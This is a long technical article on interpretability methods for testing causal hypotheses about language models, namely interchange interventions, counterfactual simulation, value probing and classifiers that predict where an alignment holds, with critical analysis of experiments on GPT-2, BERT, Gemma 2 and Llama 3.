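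Part of the improvement comes from locating the variable. On the indirect object task with Chinese names, a correctness probe scores 0.607 at the last token and 0.806 in the aligned subspace, and the swaps raise the score to 0.997. Averaged over all ten shifts, the three scores are 0.71, 0.78 and 0.86, so locating the variable and intervening on it contribute about equally.

A score with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms when errors are rare. For example, a cut-off might flag 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Among 1,000 longer Harry Potter passages, with the model 96% accurate, it would flag 32 of the 40 wrong answers and 192 of the 960 right ones, so only one flag in seven would mark an error.

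### Value probing, a cheaper substitute

Counterfactual simulation takes a lot of compute because the model generates one token per forward pass (one run through its layers). Testing an answer of N tokens against K references therefore takes N × K passes. With 98 tokens and ten references, that is 980 passes for each of the price task's two variables. Huang and colleagues did not run the method on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 because of the compute required.

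Value probing, their second method, avoids the swaps. Once DAS has found the subspace, the researcher trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from it, using only correctly answered prompts. For a new prompt, the score is the probability of the classifier's top choice:

score(x) = max over values v of P(v | activations of x in the subspace)

If the classifier gives 97% to "second" and 3% to "first", the score is 0.97. If it gives 55% and 45%, the activations lie near the boundary between the two values, and the score is 0.55. The authors estimate that scoring an input takes between half a pass and N passes. Half a pass can be enough when the variable is located at a prompt token in the middle layers, because the classifier doesn't use anything computed after that point.

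| Method | Forward passes per new input | Training on wrong answers | Average AUC over the ten shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | N | No | 0.72 |
| Correctness probe in the aligned subspace | 0.5 to N | Yes | 0.78 |
| Value probing | 0.5 to N | No | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual simulation | N × K | No | 0.86 |

On average, value probing is hardly better than plain confidence, and its results are erratic. On the story version of the indirect object task it scores 0.805, nearly as high as simulation, but with Chinese names it scores 0.611 against simulation's 0.997. This may be because the classifier measures how clearly the subspace encodes some value, not whether that value is right. It would therefore give a high score to a prompt on which the model clearly encodes the wrong position.

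Like any probing method, value probing does not show whether later layers use the information it decodes. A linear classifier can also give near-certain probabilities to activations far from any it was trained on, because its confidence keeps growing with distance from the decision boundary. The method can therefore miss the unfamiliar activations that a check on new inputs is meant to find.

However, predicting a model's behavior does not always require intervening on it. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as balanced or not, using data that fit more than one rule. They could predict how the models would behave on unfamiliar strings just by observing their attention patterns (which tokens each part of the network draws information from).

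### Who supplies the prediction on a new input

To predict the output of a swap with the high-level model, a researcher needs the value of P on the new input x. They can get it by running the high-level model on x or by working backwards from the network's answer. In the basic form of counterfactual simulation, the expected output is the model's own answer to x. For the indirect object task, Huang and colleagues allow either method of getting P.

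The two choices agree when the network answers correctly in the way the high-level model describes, but they disagree about errors:

| What happens on x | Answer | Score if P comes from the prompt | Score if P comes from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site holds the right value and later layers use it | Right | High | High |
| The site holds a wrong value and later layers use it | Wrong | Low | High |
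| The site holds the right value but later layers go wrong | Wrong | High | Low |
| The site holds nothing usable and the network gets the answer another way | Right | Low | Low |

RAVEL's misleading examples can illustrate the third row. Suppose the prompt gives two cities in Suriname and then asks about Lyon. The model stores "France" at the last token of Lyon, but the examples lead it to answer "Suriname". Copying the stored value into ten references produces "France" every time. If the expected output is the model's own answer, x scores 0, and the method rightly predicts an error. But the alignment was correct at that site, since the subspace held the correct country in a usable form. A researcher who took the 0 as a score for the alignment would reject a claim that was true of this part of the computation.

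The second row is the bigger problem for a correctness predictor. Comparing the swaps with the model's own answer tests only whether two parts of its behaviour agree, so a model that stores the wrong country and gives an answer that matches it will look reliable.

For the indirect object task, what the AUC of 0.997 implies about why Llama 3 fails on Chinese names depends on whether the expected position came from the prompt or from the model's answer. There are only two positions, so when the answer is wrong, the position it implies is always the opposite of the one in the prompt. If the expected position came from the prompt, the low scores on wrong answers mean that Llama 3 stored the wrong position. If it came from the answer, they mean that Llama 3 stored the right position but went wrong afterwards.

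Taking P from the prompt suits local IIA, which is meant to test whether L holds the correct value, but it makes little sense for predicting correctness. Anyone who can run the high-level model on x can compute the right answer and compare it with the language model's answer without any swaps. The version that doesn't take P from the prompt is useful for predicting errors but less suitable for checking an alignment.

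The model's answer does not always determine the values of the variables. In the price task, "yes" means that both boundary checks are true, but "no" does not show which one is false. Huang and colleagues therefore choose references whose variables they know. If the model says yes to x, they copy each check from x into a reference where only that check is false, and both swaps should turn "no" into "yes". If the model says no, they use references where both checks are true and look for the check whose swap turns "yes" into "no".

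These references make the swaps informative, but the procedure accepts either check as the reason for a "no". Suppose an item costs 9 dollars and the bracket is 2 to 5. The first check should be true and the second false. If the model reversed these values, it would still answer "no", and one of the two swaps would still turn "yes" into "no". We would have to compare the model's values with the correct ones to find the mistake.

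Those true values are easy to get for sums, prices and names, and a researcher can look them up in a table for cities. In MMLU, the researcher has to answer the exam question to find the position of the right option. On less familiar inputs, the variable may have no value. If a sentence introduces three people, a variable whose values are "first" and "second" does not cover the third, and the researcher would have to extend the high-level model before making any prediction. The researcher could still use Llama's own answer, but that would hide the fact that the original hypothesis does not apply.

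### Predicting correctness and checking an alignment

The results support counterfactual simulation as a way to predict errors, which is its intended purpose. They are weaker evidence that it can tell when an alignment still holds, because the experiments compare scores with whether answers were right or wrong. The released data have the same labels, with 142,805 prompts marked as correct or incorrect according to AIMS's *OOD-Prediction*, a Stanford catalogue entry. Testing the method as an alignment check would require examples where researchers know independently whether the variable matched the model's internals. Right answers reached through a different computation would be especially useful, because a low score on them should count as a success for an alignment check but an error for a correctness predictor.

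AUC also depends only on how the scores rank, not on how high they are. If a shift halved every prompt's score, the AUC would stay the same. If right answers scored 0.4 and wrong answers 0.2, the AUC would be a perfect 1, even though most swaps would fail in both groups. The 0.997 for Chinese names does not show that the position variable works on these prompts 99.7% of the time, or even most of the time. Measuring that requires the average local score among correctly answered prompts, before and after the shift.

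Huang and colleagues examined how IIA relates to AUC on familiar indirect object and RAVEL prompts, using alignments with different layers and numbers of dimensions. Alignments with higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some sites in earlier layers had high IIA but low AUC, which they explain by saying that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right.

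Such a site is useless for predicting errors, but the alignment there may still be sound. The authors suggest preferring the representation with the higher AUC when two have similar IIA, and they used AUC to choose their layers. This is sensible for their purpose, but it favours variables that fail when the model errs over variables that hold whether or not it errs. Choosing a site by AUC also requires some wrong answers, although fitting the alignment requires none.

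The high-level model for MMLU covers only part of the task. It has a variable for the position of the chosen option but none for the law or algebra needed to choose it. On a poster about the work, Huang and colleagues give a question about the degree of a field extension, with the options 0, 4, 2 and 6. The language model correctly picks B when the options are labelled A to D, but wrongly picks Delta when they are labelled Alpha to Delta. If the subspace holds "fourth" on the second prompt, swaps into ordinary questions will produce D every time, and the wrong answer will get a perfect score. On familiar MMLU prompts, simulation reaches 0.785, below the 0.810 for plain confidence, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the incomplete high-level model.

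In all five tasks, the new input x is used only as the source, so no swap tests the later layers on x. If the swaps agree with the model's answer to x, that is some evidence about those layers, but the model may have reached the same answer another way. Adding swaps with x as the base would roughly double the number of passes.

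## Finding the inputs a hypothesis covers in GPT-2

Scores for individual inputs can also show which inputs a hypothesis explains. Pîslar and colleagues begin by asking whether a hypothesis is mostly right if 70% of swaps succeed, or whether it could be completely misleading. The global score alone can't settle this, because concentrated and scattered failures can produce the same IIA. At 70%, the hypothesis might hold exactly for 837 of 1,000 inputs and fail in every swap that involves the other 163, or it might not hold for any sizeable group of inputs.

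### The largest set without a failed swap

The first papers on interchange interventions looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeds. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) did this for BERT with 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one word. For example, "the children are not holding plants" entails "the children are not holding flowers", but without "not" the second sentence entails the first. The high-level model has a variable for the relation between the two differing words, and its output step reverses that relation if the sentences contain "not".

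One experiment on BERT ran about 7 million swaps at a site in the third layer, one for every ordered pair of examples. The results form a graph in which each node is an example and an edge joins two examples if the swaps succeeded in both directions. A clique is a group of nodes with an edge between every two of them, so the hypothesis holds without exception on the examples in a clique. No known algorithm quickly finds the largest clique in every large graph, so the experiment used a simple algorithm that keeps removing poorly connected nodes until only a clique remains. It found sets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, which together make up 9% of the data.

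Each set had to include both possible relations between the words, because otherwise none of its swaps would be informative.

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied the same measure to 1,000 examples from a harder dataset, all of which BERT answered correctly. The largest perfect set had 383 examples, for a variable that records how the objects of the two sentences relate (such as "bread" and "fresh bread"). For the 12 other variables they tried, the largest sets had between 55 and 214 examples.

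This measure is too strict when failures are scattered, because a single failed swap between two inputs forces one of them out of the set. If 2% of the pairs among 1,000 inputs failed at random, IIA would be at least 98% and no input would do much worse than the others, but the largest perfect set would have no more than about 230 inputs. Pîslar, Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a stated share of failures. They also let different inputs follow different hypotheses.

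### How GPT-2 adds three numbers

Their main experiment uses the 1,000 sums X + Y + Z with numbers from 1 to 10. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it answered all of them correctly, then used DAS to look for the intermediate variable P of seven hypotheses at every layer:

- In three hypotheses, P is X, Y or Z alone, so the network still holds that number separately.
- In three others, P is X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z, so the network has added two of the numbers.
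- In the last, P is X + Y + Z, the finished sum.

The search covered a whole layer, which has 4,608 activations for the six tokens in a prompt such as "4+2+8=". It used DAS to look for a subspace of 64, 128 or 256 dimensions within these activations. The results were similar for all three sizes.

With 256 dimensions, the finished-sum hypothesis scored 100% at every layer, but this is no evidence of how GPT-2 adds. The hypothesis always predicts the source's answer, so the swap only has to carry over whatever determines that answer. A subspace that held the three numbers separately would also score 100%. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the trivial model.

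Up to layer 4, the hypotheses for X, Y and Z alone all had high IIA, which suggests that GPT-2 had not yet added any of the numbers. By layer 11, only the trivial model still worked. In the layers between, the change was gradual, and every hypothesis except the trivial one fitted only in part. The best were X + Y and Z alone, which are compatible, since a network that has added the first two numbers still has to keep the third separate. The paper suggests that GPT-2 tends to add X and Y first because each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the network has access to X but not Z when it processes Y.

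A high IIA for X + Y could also come from a subspace that stores X and Y separately. The hypotheses for X alone and Y alone stop working in later layers, which is better evidence of addition.

Pîslar and colleagues conclude from the middle-layer scores that GPT-2 is at different stages of the computation for different inputs. At layer 7, for instance, it may already have added X and Y for one sum but not for another. The scores fit this explanation but would also fit a network that stores X + Y slightly imprecisely for every input. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs to know which pairs of inputs the intervention fails on.

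### Sorting inputs with evaluation graphs

An evaluation graph records these results for each hypothesis. Its nodes are the 1,000 inputs, and the weight of the edge between two inputs is the fraction of their two swaps that succeed (0, 0.5 or 1). The average edge weight within any group of inputs is the IIA for swaps inside that group.

A full graph requires 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 swaps per hypothesis, or about 6 million for the six non-trivial hypotheses at a single layer. If the numbers ran from 1 to 100, there would be a million inputs and about a trillion swaps per hypothesis.

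The graphs are used to build a combined causal model, which divides the inputs into groups and applies a different hypothesis to each. Pîslar and colleagues give an invented example in which the network adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is 4 to 6, and adds all three numbers at once when X is larger. To find the groups in practice, they use a greedy algorithm:

1. Set a minimum IIA that every group must reach.
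2. For each hypothesis, rank the unassigned inputs by the total weight of their edges. Add them to a group in that order for as long as the group's IIA stays at or above the minimum.
3. Keep the largest of these groups, assign it to its hypothesis, and repeat with the remaining inputs.
4. Assign any inputs left at the end to the trivial model.

Take four inputs, A to D, and two hypotheses with these edge weights:

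| Pair | P = X + Y | P = Y + Z |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and D | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0 |
| B and D | 0 | 0 |
| C and D | 0 | 1 |

If the minimum is 100%, the X + Y hypothesis covers inputs A and B, and the Y + Z hypothesis covers C and D. Together, they cover all four inputs.

If the minimum is 60%, the group for X + Y can also include C, because its three edges have an average weight of 67%. This is now the largest group, so the algorithm keeps it. D has no partner left to swap with and goes to the trivial model, so only three of the four inputs are explained. Lowering the minimum has reduced coverage, even though the earlier division would also have met the lower minimum. Because the algorithm never revises a choice, it may miss a better division.

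A combined model can also reach 100% when most of the possible swaps don't count towards its score. In the example with two groups of two, only four of the 12 swaps are within a group. The combined model makes no prediction for a swap between A and C, because it gives X + Y no value on C. If a combined model divided the 1,000 sums into two equal groups, about half of the 999,000 swaps would not count.

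### Strength and faithfulness

Pîslar and colleagues use IIA as their measure of faithfulness, meaning how accurately a hypothesis describes the network. They define the strength of a hypothesis as the share of inputs it explains without falling back on the trivial model:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

Greater strength usually means lower faithfulness. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives a faithfulness of 100% and a strength of zero. Assigning every input to X + Y gives full strength, but many of the swaps at layer 7 then fail. A researcher can measure the size of a hypothesis's region of validity by choosing a minimum faithfulness and counting how many inputs the hypothesis covers at that level.

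For the sums, the analysis used layer 7 and minimums of 100%, 95%, 90% and 80%. At the higher levels, combinations covered more inputs than single hypotheses. One successful combination joined Z alone with Y + Z, as if GPT-2 had already added Z to Y for some inputs but not for others. Combining all the hypotheses gave the highest coverage. At 80%, single hypotheses covered just as many inputs as combinations.

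The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". X and Y are each true or false, the word between them is "and" or "or", and "not" can appear before X, before Y and before the brackets, which gives 64 possible inputs. GPT-2 was again fine-tuned to answer all of them correctly. It could evaluate an expression from the inside out, or it could first move the outer "not" inside the brackets, which turns "not (not X and Y)" into "X or not Y".

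The table shows how many inputs different hypotheses covered at 100% faithfulness in layer 10. The "left side" is X after applying any "not" directly in front of it.

| Variables combined | Best single hypothesis | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| X, and the left side | 50% or less | 75% |
| Whether "not" precedes X, and the left side | 50% or less | 75% |
| Whether "not" precedes X, and the left side after the outer "not" | Below 50% | 88% |

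Alignments that have no effect on the output could achieve much of this coverage. In half of the 64 expressions, the right side determines the answer, because "and" with a false right side is always false and "or" with a true right side is always true. All the hypotheses in the table predict no change for swaps among these 32 inputs, so an alignment with no effect would match every prediction. A second such alignment could cover 16 of the remaining 32 inputs, those that share a value of its variable. Together they would cover 48 inputs, or 75%.

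The two combinations at 75% do no better than alignments that carry no information, and the one at 88% covers eight more inputs. The papers from 2020 and 2021 guarded against this by requiring at least one informative swap in every perfect set, but the greedy algorithm doesn't require one.

The alignments in GPT-2 evidently carry some information. When the minimum interchange intervention accuracy is set at 80%, every hypothesis covers all 64 inputs, whereas an alignment with no effect would score about 75% over all the inputs for the variables in the table. That margin is narrow, however, and is little evidence of whether the groups found at 100% are meaningful.

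The sums are less vulnerable to this problem. No more than 100 of the 1,000 inputs share the same value of X or of X + Y, so an alignment with no effect could cover at most 10% of inputs per hypothesis at 100% faithfulness. Six hypotheses could still cover a substantial share together, and comparing the coverage with that of alignments with no effect would show how much of it is real.

### Where a new input belongs

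The algorithm must test all the pairs of inputs before it can list the inputs each hypothesis covers. Neither task leaves any new inputs for testing the result. The researchers fitted the alignments for the sums with 256,000 training examples drawn from the same 1,000 inputs. For the logic task they used 4,096, which equals the number of ordered pairs of the 64 inputs, including each input paired with itself. The coverage figures therefore measure how well the hypotheses fit inputs the researchers had already used.

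Suppose GPT-2 correctly answers the sum 11 + 2 + 5, which is not in the lists. If the groups followed a rule based on the size of X, as in the invented example, the rule would place the new sum immediately, but the algorithm doesn't look for rules. A researcher could instead compute local IIA against reference inputs from each group, using that group's hypothesis and alignment. With 20 references for each of six hypotheses, this would take 240 swaps, plus the ordinary run and the runs that record activations.

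Even if the new input failed all six tests, GPT-2 might still be following one of the hypotheses, because each hypothesis has only one alignment per layer and the variable could be somewhere else for this input. Geiger and colleagues similarly noted in 2020 that BERT might store the relation between two words at different sites for different examples.

Their largest perfect set also suggests that the inputs in a group can share recognisable features. Its 98 examples contained only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words (such as "flowers" in the pair "plants" and "flowers"), so membership seems to have depended partly on vocabulary. When there is such a pattern, a researcher may be able to predict an input's group without running any swaps on it, and Li and colleagues have since trained classifiers to do so.

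## Predicting where a hypothesis fails in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

These classifiers are the last step of a method that Li and colleagues published in May 2026. Like the evaluation graphs for GPT-2, the method starts with swaps between many pairs of inputs, but it uses only one hypothesis and one alignment. It finds inputs on which that alignment works, then trains a classifier to recognise more of them. Li and colleagues applied the method to a logic task in GPT-2 small, a retrieval task in Google's Gemma 2 and facts about cities in Meta's Llama 3.1.

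### From swaps to a classifier

The method goes as follows:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment for the variable, using DAS or another method.
3. Run the swaps between every two inputs in both directions, and look for groups in which nearly all pairs pass both ways.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to.

The search for groups uses the same kind of graph as the 2020 experiment on BERT, where an edge connects two inputs if both swaps between them pass. A group's density is the share of its pairs that have an edge. A clique has a density of 100%, and a quasi-clique is a group that reaches some lower threshold. Li and colleagues set the threshold at 98% in every experiment so that a few failures would not break up a large group.

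Density is stricter than IIA, because a pair that passes in only one direction adds half a pass to IIA but nothing to density. If failures in the two directions are independent, a group with an IIA of 90% has a density of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

An exact search for the largest clique is impractical in large graphs (the problem is NP-hard), so the authors use a greedy search:

1. Take the ten inputs with the most edges as starting points.
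2. From each one, keep adding the input that leaves the group densest, and stop when any addition would push the density below 98%.
3. Keep the largest of the ten groups, remove its members from the graph and search again among the rest.
4. After a set number of groups, put all remaining inputs in an "other" group.

The 98% threshold applies to the whole group. In a group of ten, every pair has to pass, because one failure among 45 pairs would lower the density to 97.8%. A group of 100 has 4,950 pairs and can have 99 failures and still reach 98%, so it can include one input that fails with all 99 others. The search will add such an input if no better candidate is left. An input in a large group may therefore have a much lower local IIA than the group's average.

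### How failed swaps revealed a missing variable

In the logic task, GPT-2 small receives six tokens, t₀ to t₅, and must determine whether "(A and B) or C" is true, where A means "t₂ and t₄ differ", B means "t₀ and t₅ differ" and C means "t₁ and t₃ are the same". The fine-tuned network answers correctly 99.7% of the time.

Li and colleagues deliberately began with an incomplete hypothesis, whose only variable was the final answer. At one site in layer 7, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of about 78%. The search then divided the inputs into a main group where "A and B" was false and another where it was true, although the hypothesis had no variable for "A and B".

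When "A and B" is false, the answer equals C, so a site that carries only C can look as if it carries the answer. Suppose that A and B are both true on the source and C is false, while "A and B" is false on the base. The source's answer is "true", so the hypothesis that the site carries the answer predicts "true" after the swap. But the swap copies only C, which is false, so the network outputs "false".

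The score fits this explanation. If A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, a site that carries only C would score 81% on the original hypothesis, while an alignment that did nothing would score 53%. A direct search with DAS also located C at this site.

They then treated "A and B" as a separate variable. DAS found one site that encoded it almost perfectly and an earlier site that fit only partially. Grouping the inputs by swaps at the earlier site separated them by the value of A. They had started with only the output and worked out the full expression by looking at what distinguished the groups.

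### Finding a person by position

The test in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a 2-billion-parameter chat model, uses prompts with ten short statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis is that Gemma identifies the statement the question is about, stores that statement's position (0 to 9) and then uses the position to look up the person.

Suppose the source prompt's question is about position 1 and the base prompt's question is about position 9. After a swap, Gemma should output the name at position 1 in the base prompt. Suppose that name is "Kate", which is not the correct answer to either prompt. Gemma would not output "Kate" if the swap copied the source's answer or had no effect.

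Li and colleagues swapped the whole layer 15 activation vector at the end of the question, without searching for a subspace. They used 512 prompts that Gemma answered correctly, which gives 261,632 swaps. Only 24% of the pairs passed both ways. An alignment that did nothing would score about 10% if the questions were spread evenly over the ten positions, because it would pass only when both questions were about the same position.

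Most prompts in the group that passed were about positions 0, 1, 2 and 9. The remaining prompts were mostly about positions 3 to 8.

Two classifiers were trained to accept or reject unseen prompts. One received only the position and learned to accept positions 0, 1, 2 and 9 and reject the rest. Among the prompts it accepted, IIA was 90% and density was 81%, so about 18% of the pairs passed in one direction only and about 1% failed in both. Scoring each prompt separately as source and as base could show whether particular prompts cause the one-way failures.

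The other classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given input. Among the prompts it accepted, IIA was 98% and density was 97%. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about where the hypothesis works that the position alone does not provide. But a classifier can also raise both percentages by accepting fewer prompts, so a full comparison must include how many prompts each one accepts.

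### What happens in the middle positions

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) had already found that position works best at the two ends of a list and worked out what happens in between. They describe three mechanisms and use swaps for which each one predicts a different answer.

In their example, the base is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. The source is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Ann loves. After a swap at the last token, the possible answers are:

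- "jam" if the activations carry the position, since the source's question is about the second pair;
- "ale" if they carry the name in the question, since Ann's drink in the base is ale (the lexical mechanism);
- "pie" if they carry a pointer to the source's answer, since pie also occurs in the base (the reflexive mechanism).

With 20 groups in the prompt, the position almost entirely determined Gemma's output at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of outputs. Many of the other outputs named something from a nearby group, as if the position had become imprecise.

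The reflexive mechanism needed a further check, because the swap could also have produced "pie" by copying the finished answer. This check used a source whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the base. A swap at the same layer no longer produced the source's answer, but a swap one layer later did. The activations at the earlier layer therefore held a pointer that the network could follow only if the word was in the prompt.

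The position of the answer within its group affects which mechanism the model relies on most. A language model processes text from left to right, so in "Tim loves tea" the activations at "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea. The lexical mechanism therefore has little information to use when the question is who loves tea, and the model relies more on the pointer. When the answer comes last in its group, the model relies mostly on the lexical mechanism.

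In the prompts about cups and beer, the answer is the person, who comes first. When the source question is about a middle position, the swap should therefore often make Gemma name the source's own answer, if that person also appears in the base. Each prompt uses ten names from a pool of 20, so if the names are chosen at random, the person will appear in the base about half the time. When the person is absent, Gemma's answer depends on the blurred position and may be a neighbour of the predicted person.

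Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in one causal model. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups that the position, the name in the question and the pointer pick out. The model gives group i the score

Y_i = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] × 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] × 1{i = i_R}

and converts the scores into probabilities. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on the position. The other two terms each add weight to a single group. For each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, the authors averaged Gemma's output over 150 swaps. They fitted the weights and the width to 70% of these averages and kept the rest for validation and testing.

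The table compares the predicted probabilities with Gemma's on the test combinations. A score of 1 means that the two distributions are identical.

| Causal model | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the name in the question | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
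| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

On its own, the exact position predicts worse than giving every group the same probability, because it puts all its probability on one group and is often wrong. Allowing for blur makes up much of the shortfall. The scores describe average behaviour over many swaps, so a score of 0.95 does not mean that the combined model predicts 95% of individual outputs.

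The same three mechanisms appear in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The position hypothesis thus fails in the middle because the swapped activations carry other variables that it leaves out, which is similar to why the first hypothesis failed in the logic task. But here the position gradually becomes less precise towards the middle, so the boundary between positions 2 and 3 depends partly on the 98% threshold.

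### The language of a city in Llama 3.1

The third experiment uses city prompts from RAVEL, such as "People in Paris speak". The hypothesis is that Llama 3.1 8B stores a city's language in a subspace at the last token of the city's name. Copying the subspace's value from the Paris prompt into a prompt about San Francisco should then change "English" to "French", but leave the answer unchanged when the prompt asks for San Francisco's continent or time zone.

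Li and colleagues fitted the alignment with multi-task DAS (MDAS), which trains a subspace on both requirements at once. The method comes from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, who compared it with ordinary DAS in Llama 2 7B. Their results for the language subspace, in percent, show the trade-off:

| Test | DAS | MDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Language changes as predicted, new cities | 74.0 | 51.7 |
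| Language changes as predicted, new prompt templates | 54.0 | 20.0 |
| Other answers stay the same, new cities | 36.3 | 86.4 |
| Other answers stay the same, new prompt templates | 27.7 | 90.3 |

MDAS preserves the other answers much better but changes the language less often. Country and language are especially hard to separate, and all five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tested had trouble with this pair.

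In Llama 3.1, the MDAS alignment had an IIA of 14.3% on held-out data. This low score counts against the alignment, but the model may still have a language variable. The best entry in the BlackboxNLP competition reached 79% for the same variable in the same model, although with a different set of swaps. *HyperDAS* (2025) also reports better results than MDAS on RAVEL in the closely related Llama 3 8B, using about 2.4 times the training compute for the country variable.

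About 10% of the pairs in Llama 3.1 passed in both directions. The search found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. The remaining cities, grouped together, had a very low IIA. A classifier trained on sparse autoencoder features placed unseen inputs in the right group 90% of the time.

### Passing when the variable does not vary

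The English and Spanish groups have about the same IIA as the region that the better classifier found in Gemma, but their scores are much weaker evidence. For a swap between Boston and Leeds, the high-level model predicts "English", which Llama would have answered without the swap. A subspace with no influence on the output would pass this swap and every other swap between two English-speaking cities.

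How much this matters depends on how mixed the groups are. If 90% of the cities in a group spoke one language and 10% spoke another, an alignment that did nothing would pass only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the swaps, and a score of 98% would be real evidence. Such an alignment reaches 98% only when about 99% of the group speaks one language. Li and colleagues report that the groups match single languages "almost exactly", so an alignment that does nothing could produce nearly the same scores.

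The split between the two groups is evidence against the alignment. If the subspace carried "English" and "Spanish" in a form that later layers could use, swaps between Boston and Madrid would have passed in both directions, and the search would have put both cities in one group. With fewer groups, the search separated English from everything else, and Spanish split off only when the search could use another group.

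Even the overall density of 10% may have little to do with the alignment. RAVEL has 159 values for language, with English and Spanish among the most common. If 25% of the cities were English-speaking and 18% Spanish-speaking, 9.5% of all pairs would share one of these two languages.

Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS has collapsed the representation of language into a few coarse clusters. An empty subspace would explain the groups just as well, but this one may not be completely empty. If the 14.3% and the 10% refer to the same pairs, about 9% of pairs passed in only one direction. With an empty subspace and correctly answered prompts, a pair would pass in both directions if its languages matched and fail in both if they differed. The one-way passes are therefore better evidence than the 98% scores that the subspace carries some information about language.

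In Gemma, the accepted prompts cover four positions. If these are equally common, the position hypothesis predicts a changed answer for three-quarters of the swaps, and an alignment that did nothing would score about 25%. The classifiers' regions scored 90% and 98%, so the hypothesis works in those regions.

The logic task contains uninformative groups too. Where "A and B" is true, the final answer is always "true", so swapping the answer between two such inputs should change nothing. In the later round, A is false for every input in the main group, so "A and B" is always false there. High scores within these groups don't show whether the site carries the variable. The conclusions about the missing variables rest on failed swaps between groups and on the separate DAS searches.

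A researcher can screen for this problem by running the same search with an alignment that does nothing, as a control. In Gemma, each group would then contain a single position, or about 10% of the prompts, while the rule the position classifier learned covers about 40%. In Llama, the control would produce an English group and a Spanish group, much like the real result.

Informative swaps can also pass for the wrong reason if two quantities always agree within a region. In the main group of the logic task, the final answer and C are the same, so no swap inside the group can show which of them the site carries. The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives a simpler example, a network whose two inputs are always both 0 or both 1. A causal model that misdescribes the network's computation still counts as a valid abstraction, and its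 mistake appears only when the two inputs differ.

### Using the classifier on new inputs

A classifier can flag a new input without running any swaps. For the retrieval task, a researcher runs Gemma on the prompt up to layer 15, passes the activations through the sparse autoencoder and reads off the predicted group. A local test with 20 reference inputs would take 41 runs. But the graph behind the classifier took 261,632 swaps, so the classifier uses less total computation than running the local test every time only after about 6,500 new prompts.

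Any problem with the groups also affects the prediction. In Llama, the groups correspond to the language of the city, so the classifier can do well just by recognising English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, which a researcher could do with a table of cities. Its 90% accuracy should also be compared with that of a classifier that always chooses "other languages", which would be right whenever the city belonged to that group. Li and colleagues inspected the features with the highest weights, but this did not help much because the features' descriptions were only loosely connected with the languages.

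The classifiers were trained and tested only on inputs that the model answered correctly. On a wrongly answered prompt, the classifier will still predict a group, but there is no swap result to check that prediction against. For the retrieval task, a program can find the correct person and screen out the prompts Gemma gets wrong, which are less than 2% of the total. Screening is harder when nobody knows the right answer in advance.

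All the unseen inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the tests do not cover distribution shift. The experiments by Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a shift would move the region of validity. The rule for Gemma accepts position 9 because it is the last of ten positions. In a prompt with 20 groups, position 9 is in the middle, where the hypothesis usually fails, but the rule would still accept it.

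Longer prompts cause a similar problem at the start of the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups in another retrieval task for Gemma. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the position signal almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group. A rule that accepts positions 1 and 2 would then be wrong about both. The position classifier could not detect this change, because its only input is the position, which the filler doesn't alter. Running swaps on even a small sample of the longer prompts would reveal it.

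## Perfect scores in untrained networks

Success in swaps on a new input is evidence about the network only if the alignment could have failed them. Most of the alignments so far used neurons, rotations or whole activation vectors, so the alignment map could do little to produce passes by itself. The general definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel, reports that with a flexible enough map, language models that still had their random starting weights scored 100% on the indirect object task.

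### A theorem about unrestricted maps

After a swap, the inverse of the alignment map has to turn the mixed coordinates back into activations, as DAS does by reversing its rotation. The map must therefore be invertible, but the definition does not require it to be simple.

The theorem concerns maps of any complexity. It says that a perfect alignment exists between any high-level causal model of a task and any network that solves the task. Every swap then passes, even if the network works in a completely different way. The proof needs five assumptions:

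- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them one after another. This is true of text and of digital images.
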